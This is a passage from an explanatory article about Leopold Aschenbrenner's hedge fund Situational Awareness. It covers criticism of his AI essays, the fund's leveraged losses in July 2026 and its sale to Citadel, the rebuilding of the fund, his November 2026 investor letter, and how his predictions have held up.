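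Some researchers who worry that AI could cause a catastrophe felt betrayed. Aschenbrenner had come out of their community, and they thought he had turned their arguments for caution into a sales pitch. "They basically think he sold out," a former OpenAI governance researcher told Goldman. Another former OpenAI researcher said that either Aschenbrenner no longer thought the danger was a big deal or he was "arguably being disingenuous". He may instead have thought the danger was serious but solvable, which is closer to what he wrote, and that money and influence would help him do something about it. Some other researchers agreed with most of his predictions and were glad to see them reach more people.

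Critics argued that talk of a race with China can help start one. If officials in Washington believe that Beijing is racing to build AGI, they will speed up, giving Beijing reason to do the same. Aaronson, who admired the essays, shared this worry. He feared that people who wanted to accelerate AI at all costs would use them, "even if Leopold doesn't believe that". Aschenbrenner's answer, in effect, is that China will compete whatever he writes, so the United States should protect its lead. The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether the two countries could have agreed to slow down.

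A former strategist in effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with close ties to AI safety, also objected that a fund of this size was "meaningfully providing capital" to AI. Effective altruists often approve of getting rich to give the money away, but the strategist's concern was where the fund invested. The objection is weak for most of the fund's trades in listed shares, because the money goes to whoever sold the shares rather than to the company. It is stronger for funding rounds like those of Anthropic and MatX, which gave the companies new money to spend on AI.

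Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI risk, raised several of these concerns within weeks of the launch. In *On Dwarkesh's Podcast with Leopold Aschenbrenner*, he thanked Aschenbrenner above all for setting out his beliefs in such detail, and called him "a worthy opponent". But he thought Aschenbrenner was "dangerously wrong" about how easily people could keep control of superintelligence. He thought so much of the argument rested on this optimism that some of the proposed remedies might do harm instead of good. He also worried that the new fund "may make our situation worse rather than better", but did not explain how.

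Mowshowitz strongly disagreed that cooperation with China was bound to fail. If it was impossible, he thought American unwillingness was a more likely reason than Chinese unwillingness. He also argued that the essays' concern about theft weakened the case for racing, because the United States gained nothing by improving its software faster as long as China could steal the trained models. And he doubted that governments would take charge in time. Aschenbrenner had cited COVID as a precedent for a late but drastic response, and Mowshowitz replied that with AGI, a similar delay could mean the government discovered too late that it was no longer in control. These objections concern Aschenbrenner's policies more than his investments. Mowshowitz accepted the forecast for the sake of argument and noticed that it implied electricity was heavily underpriced, and the fund later bet heavily on that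 idea.

Only one published comment was about Friedman. A former OpenAI researcher told Goldman that Friedman was known for "zeitgeist hacking", which she explained as backing people who can capture the mood of the moment and turn it into influence. She added that supporting Aschenbrenner fitted this pattern perfectly. If the researcher was right, Friedman may have cared less about whether AGI would arrive by 2027 than about whether Aschenbrenner could get powerful people to listen. This is plausible given that a former OpenAI researcher, possibly the same one, called understanding the zeitgeist Aschenbrenner's "superpower" and said the essays' timing was perfect even if the details were wrong.

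The remark is still thin evidence about Friedman's motives. Goldman granted anonymity to sources who feared the consequences of speaking about powerful people, so readers cannot tell how well this one knew Friedman or whether the source was involved in the deal. The article names no other investment that fits the pattern and includes no reply from Friedman. He also committed his money before the essays were public, so he would have had to predict that Aschenbrenner's ideas would catch on, which is a useful skill for any venture investor. An investor can also back someone for being persuasive and still think he is right.

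## The July 2026 losses and their aftermath

In July 2026 Situational Awareness lost about two-thirds of its investors' money and came close to failing. Before the US stock market opened on Thursday 30 July, it sold most of its listed shares to Citadel, the investment firm run by Ken Griffin, and used the cash to pay off its lenders. It kept its stakes in private companies, including Anthropic, and continued to operate.

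### How the fund nearly failed

The fund had borrowed heavily to buy shares in a small group of memory-chip makers and data-centre companies. Its largest disclosed holdings at the end of March included Nebius, Sandisk, Micron and CoreWeave, and all four fell more than 35 per cent in July, according to *Star AI investor Leopold Aschenbrenner is unwinding trades after steep losses* (Faber, 2026). Investors had begun to doubt that spending on AI infrastructure would pay off. The fund had also shorted software companies such as Adobe, but those shares rose, so positions that would normally cushion a fund in a falling market added to its losses.

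Borrowing multiplied the damage. The table gives the share of its own capital that a fund loses when its shares fall, ignoring interest and assuming it doesn't sell on the way down:

| Invested per dollar of capital | Shares fall 10% | Shares fall 22% | Shares fall 35% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 10% | 22% | 35% |
| $2 | 20% | 44% | 70% |
| $3 | 30% | 66% | 105% |
| $4 | 40% | 88% | 140% |

A fund that loses more than 100 per cent of its capital can't repay its lenders in full, so they act long before that. A fund with $100 of its own money and $200 of loans can buy $300 of shares. If the shares fall 10 per cent, they are worth $270, and the fund has $70 left after its debts. It now holds almost four dollars of shares for each dollar of capital. To get back to three, it must sell $60 of shares, more than a fifth of its holding. Lenders make a margin call, which is a demand for more collateral,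 and a fund without spare cash has to sell shares to meet it. If the fund is large, its sales push the price down further and lead to another margin call.

Accounts of the fund's borrowing differ. Roytburg (2026), in *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel*, cited a Wall Street Journal report that the fund was leveraged three to four times, and took this to mean three or four borrowed dollars for every dollar of capital. Leverage of three more often means three dollars invested per dollar of capital, two of them borrowed. Son mentioned reports of leverage as high as 400 per cent. Leverage at either level across all the fund's holdings would have wiped it out if the shares fell by 35 per cent. A 67 per cent loss fits an average closer to two dollars invested per dollar of capital. The higher figures may describe only the listed shares, since about a third of the holdings were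 in private companies, or the fund may have sold some shares before prices reached their lowest.

Barclays turned the fund away shortly before the crisis because it was so concentrated in one sector. Other banks had offered to lend it four to five times its capital, according to Bloomberg's account, which NDTV republished as *He Was Called The "Nostradamus" Of AI, Then His Fund Lost Billions*. Days before the sale, Aschenbrenner had told investors that the fund was up 439 per cent for the first half of the year and invited them to add money by 1 August, according to The Decoder's *Aschenbrenner's AI thesis could be correct, his timing and leverage were not*.

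Aschenbrenner partly blamed short sellers. The Journal reported that rival traders had worked out what he owned and bet against it, expecting him to have to sell. He compared the result to a bank run, with "vulnerability begetting more vulnerability". But Bob Sloan, founder of the short-selling data firm S3 Partners, found no evidence of widespread "predatory trading", according to Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness losses driven by crowded AI trades, not short-seller attack*. The number of shares sold short had roughly doubled over the year at T1 Energy and the data-centre company Iren, but had fallen at Sandisk and Applied Digital. Sloan also estimated that 30 to 40 per cent of the short selling in CoreWeave and Core Scientific came from traders hedging bonds that convert into shares. His data make a broad attack unlikely, but rivals could have exploited the fund's weakness by selling shares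 they already owned, which would not appear in short-selling data.

By Wednesday 29 July Aschenbrenner was trying to sell whatever he could. Late that night he agreed to sell $3.5 billion of the Anthropic stake to a group led by the investment firms Greenoaks and Sequoia, but he pulled out the next morning, according to 张, in *华尔街“AI股神”7月单月亏67%，清仓后致信道歉*. By then he had a deal with Citadel, which took about $16 billion of listed positions at more than 10 per cent below market value, costing the fund at least $1.6 billion. Zuckerman, Rudegeair and Gardizy (2026), in *Citadel Buys Situational Awareness’s Stock Portfolio After Big Losses in AI*, reported that Citadel bought only the shares financed with borrowed money and that the fund kept the rest, but several later accounts said Citadel bought the whole public portfolio.

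Shares in the fund's companies jumped on Thursday after news of the sale came out. Borrowing had forced the fund to sell just before a recovery, as The Decoder concluded, but the sale itself helped cause that recovery. Sosnick (2026) explained in *Awareness of a Leveraged Situation* that prices rose because a forced seller had left the market. If the fund had somehow held on for another day, traders would still have expected it to sell.

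### How much the fund lost

Son and Bloomberg reported that the fund had $45 billion in assets in early July and about $10 billion after the sale. Faber called it a $24 billion fund on the morning of the sale, and the Journal wrote of "well over $20 billion". None of them said whether the figure included borrowed money.

If a 67 per cent loss left the fund with $10 billion, it had about $30 billion at the start of the month. Its earlier returns suggest a similar figure. The fund was up about 270 per cent for the year at the end of May and 439 per cent at the end of June, a gain of about 46 per cent in June. The Journal's June report had put the fund at more than $20 billion, and a 46 per cent gain on $20 billion would bring it to about $29 billion. The $24 billion figure may therefore have been a few weeks old. The $45 billion figure may have included some borrowed money, since a 67 per cent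 loss on $45 billion of investors' money would have left about $15 billion.

Calcalist cited a Reuters report that applied the 67 per cent loss to the $16 billion public portfolio, but Aschenbrenner's letter to investors gave it as the loss for the whole fund. The letter is almost certainly right, because a fund that is up 439 per cent and then loses 67 per cent is still up 78 per cent, which matches the gain of about 80 per cent for the year that he reported in the same letter.

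### The backers and what they may have left

Patrick and John Collison spent hours at the fund's offices while Aschenbrenner negotiated with Citadel and a rival bidder, Millennium, until well past midnight, the Journal reported. No published account places Friedman or Gross there. Bloomberg mentioned them only as early investors who had since joined Meta's AI efforts. Neither man is known to have commented on the losses, helped with the rescue, withdrawn money or lost any. The lack of reports proves little, because private investors rarely have to disclose such things.

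The fund's returns give some idea of what an investor from the start could still have. By the end of May the fund had turned each dollar into about eleven. A 67 per cent loss on eleven dollars leaves about $3.60, but that calculation skips the large gain in June. A better estimate uses the fund's gain of 88.5 per cent for the year through September, which Aschenbrenner reported in November. On that basis, an original investor had about $5.60 for every dollar at the end of September. People who invested later did much worse:

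| Date of investment | Value of $100 at the end of September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Launch of the fund | about $560 |
| Start of 2026 | about $189 |
| End of May 2026 | about $51 |
| End of June 2026 | about $35 |

Jane Street's returns show how much the timing of investments in the fund mattered. *Jane Street lost $15 billion in its first down month* (Doherty, Natarajan and Benitez, 2026) reports that the July losses left the firm's stake flat for the year but still up over the life of the investment. The fund was up about 80 per cent for the year at that point, so Jane Street had probably added money during 2026 at much higher prices.

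Friedman's actual return is unknown. He may have held his original stake throughout and made several times his money, added more near the fund's peak, or sold before July. The table's figures are based on ordinary fees, and an anchor investor may have negotiated lower ones.

### Rebuilding the fund

In August the SEC subpoenaed large banks for information about the fund's trading. Parmar, Doherty and White (2026), in *SEC subpoenas Wall Street banks over Situational Awareness*, noted that such an inquiry can end without action and doesn't mean a firm is the target. The fund promised to cooperate and said regulators could be expected to look closely at funds with high returns or dramatic losses.

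Aschenbrenner was investing again within a week of the sale. *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s AI fund lost most of its value* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported a new $400 million bet on 6 August. The fund's filing for the end of September showed more than $440 million in SharonAI, an Australian company that rents out computing power for AI. It also listed smaller stakes in other data-centre and Bitcoin-mining companies, and call options on Nebius, Sandisk and Bloom Energy, according to Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness rebuilt AI exposure ahead of October selloff*.

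AI shares fell again in October, when SharonAI lost 58 per cent, Iren 41 per cent and Nebius 35 per cent. The filing covers only one day, so it does not show whether the fund still owned the shares. If it kept all its SharonAI shares, it lost about $255 million on them that month. That would be a large loss on one company but only about 2.5 per cent of a $10 billion fund, and without borrowed money it would not have triggered a margin call.

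By November Aschenbrenner was discussing a relaunch, informally called "Situational Awareness 2.0", with banks and investors, according to Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch*. The plans included borrowing again and raising new money in 2027, but he had settled neither. JPMorgan had withdrawn its lending. The fund had about 30 employees, up from eight in a June filing, and was looking for a chief risk officer.

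Before Anthropic went public, the fund's stake in the company was worth an estimated $5 billion, close to half of the fund's assets. Aschenbrenner had removed the fund's borrowing, but it still depended heavily on one company. His fiancée at the time of the July crisis, Avital Balwit, was chief of staff to Anthropic's chief executive.

### The letter of November 2026

On 24 November Aschenbrenner sent investors a 167-page letter. The fund had lost 65 per cent after fees in the third quarter and was not taking new money for now. He had suspended short selling and borrowing, but he expected to resume short selling eventually and did not rule out smaller loans. "Volatility, yes; existential risk, even if we are totally wrong, never," he wrote, as quoted in Dina's *After a 65% loss, Aschenbrenner bets on Anthropic and against Nvidia* (2026).

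The fund still used options, according to *爆仓的“AI股神”写了一封167页的长信* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网. A call option can gain or lose value much faster than the share it covers, so buying one has some of the effect of borrowing. But the buyer can lose no more than the price of the option and never faces a margin call on it, so buying options is compatible with his promise.

Aschenbrenner forecast "full-on superintelligence" in 2028. According to 凤凰网's *AI股神”167页投资信引爆硅谷，马斯克亲自下场点评* (2026), he expects Anthropic's Claude models to fully automate half of the company's research and development by June 2027 and 95 per cent by November, with AI researchers better than any human by the end of that year.

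This is almost the essays' timetable of AGI by 2027 and superintelligence perhaps a year later. The letter kept both dates and added intermediate steps that outsiders can check much sooner. Aschenbrenner conceded that the curve behind the automation dates was a hypothesis, not fitted to data. His evidence included figures from Anthropic, where AI agents now do 19 hours of work for each hour a human researcher works, and engineers each deliver more than 45 times as much code as in 2024. These figures measure activity, and research may not speed up in proportion. The letter acknowledged that experiments still depend on scarce chips and human judgement.

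Aschenbrenner made a bolder forecast about revenue in the letter. He expected OpenAI and Anthropic together to be earning more than $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027, about seven times their current rate. They could reach $1 trillion if, for example, 50,000 companies each paid them $20 million a year. Anthropic's annualised revenue had already risen from $1 billion at the start of 2025 to $81 billion in October 2026. But according to 虎嗅网's *周末两条刷屏内容都关于Anthropic，人类工作终结* (2026), the letter gave the labs' usual revenue growth as about fourfold a year, so their already rapid growth would have to speed up to meet the forecast.

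### Whether the losses refute the essays

Technology investors and Wall Street reacted differently to the crisis. Within days, some technology investors were asking to put money into the fund, which turned them away, according to Hedgeweek's *Silicon Valley investors still backing Aschenbrenner despite hedge fund turmoil*. People on Wall Street focused more on the borrowing and the lack of experience. Jerry Diao, who runs a Wall Street coaching firm, told Son that many people had expected a blow-up sooner or later, even if Aschenbrenner turned out to be right about AI. The November letter renewed the split, according to The Economist's *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s letter is wacky—and important* (2026). Elon Musk mocked the fund's name, then wrote that Aschenbrenner was right about superintelligence and robots but that timing mattered greatly for an investor.

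The losses are poor evidence about AI progress. Share prices fell because investors doubted that companies would earn enough from their spending, and nothing in reports of the July losses suggests that models had stopped improving. The fund's earlier gains likewise did not show that AGI would arrive in 2027.

The July losses count against Aschenbrenner's judgement of prices. He told Patel in 2024 that markets were underestimating AGI, and by mid-2026 he was still betting heavily on shares that had already risen enormously. Forced selling explains part of the July fall, but AI shares fell sharply again in October, after the fund had sold most of its portfolio. This suggests many investors thought the shares had become too expensive, which can happen during a real technological revolution. Friedman made much the same point in 2024 when he called AI both a bubble and a revolution.

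The borrowing was the clearest mistake. Cliff Asness, who runs the investment firm AQR, joked in The Free Press' *How to Lose $35 Billion* that "you never go full Kelly". The Kelly criterion is a formula for the bet size that makes money grow fastest in the long run. In its simplest form for shares, the amount to invest per dollar of capital is the expected yearly return above the cost of borrowing, divided by the square of the volatility (how widely returns swing from year to year). If a group of AI shares has a volatility of 60 per cent, investing three dollars per dollar of capital makes sense only if an investor expects the shares to return about 108 per cent a year above the cost of borrowing (3 × 0.6²). Even an investor who follows the formula exactly with the right inputs has a one-in-three chance of being down by two-thirds at some point.

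An investor who believed the essays might have expected returns that high. The finance professor Aswath Damodaran made a similar diagnosis in August. According to 虎嗅网's summary, he blamed the losses less on the bet on AI than on how conviction had affected the size of the positions. Confidence in the forecast may therefore have contributed to the losses even if the forecast was sound. Aschenbrenner failed by his own standard, since he had told Patel that his first priority was to avoid a blow-up.

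The essays are better judged by their predictions than by the fund's returns. In *How did Leo do*, Harris (2026) had Claude check the main claims against evidence up to March 2026. One reader replied that Aschenbrenner had done "pretty darn well" except on the race with China. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), a later assessment on the same forum, rated three major predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade.

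Aschenbrenner was clearly wrong to predict that open-source models would fade. The error matters most for the essays' security programme, because locking down American laboratories protects less of a lead if anyone can download a model nearly as good. In 2023 Friedman expected that capable models would spread widely and that the labs' secrets would not last, and his view has held up better than Aschenbrenner's.
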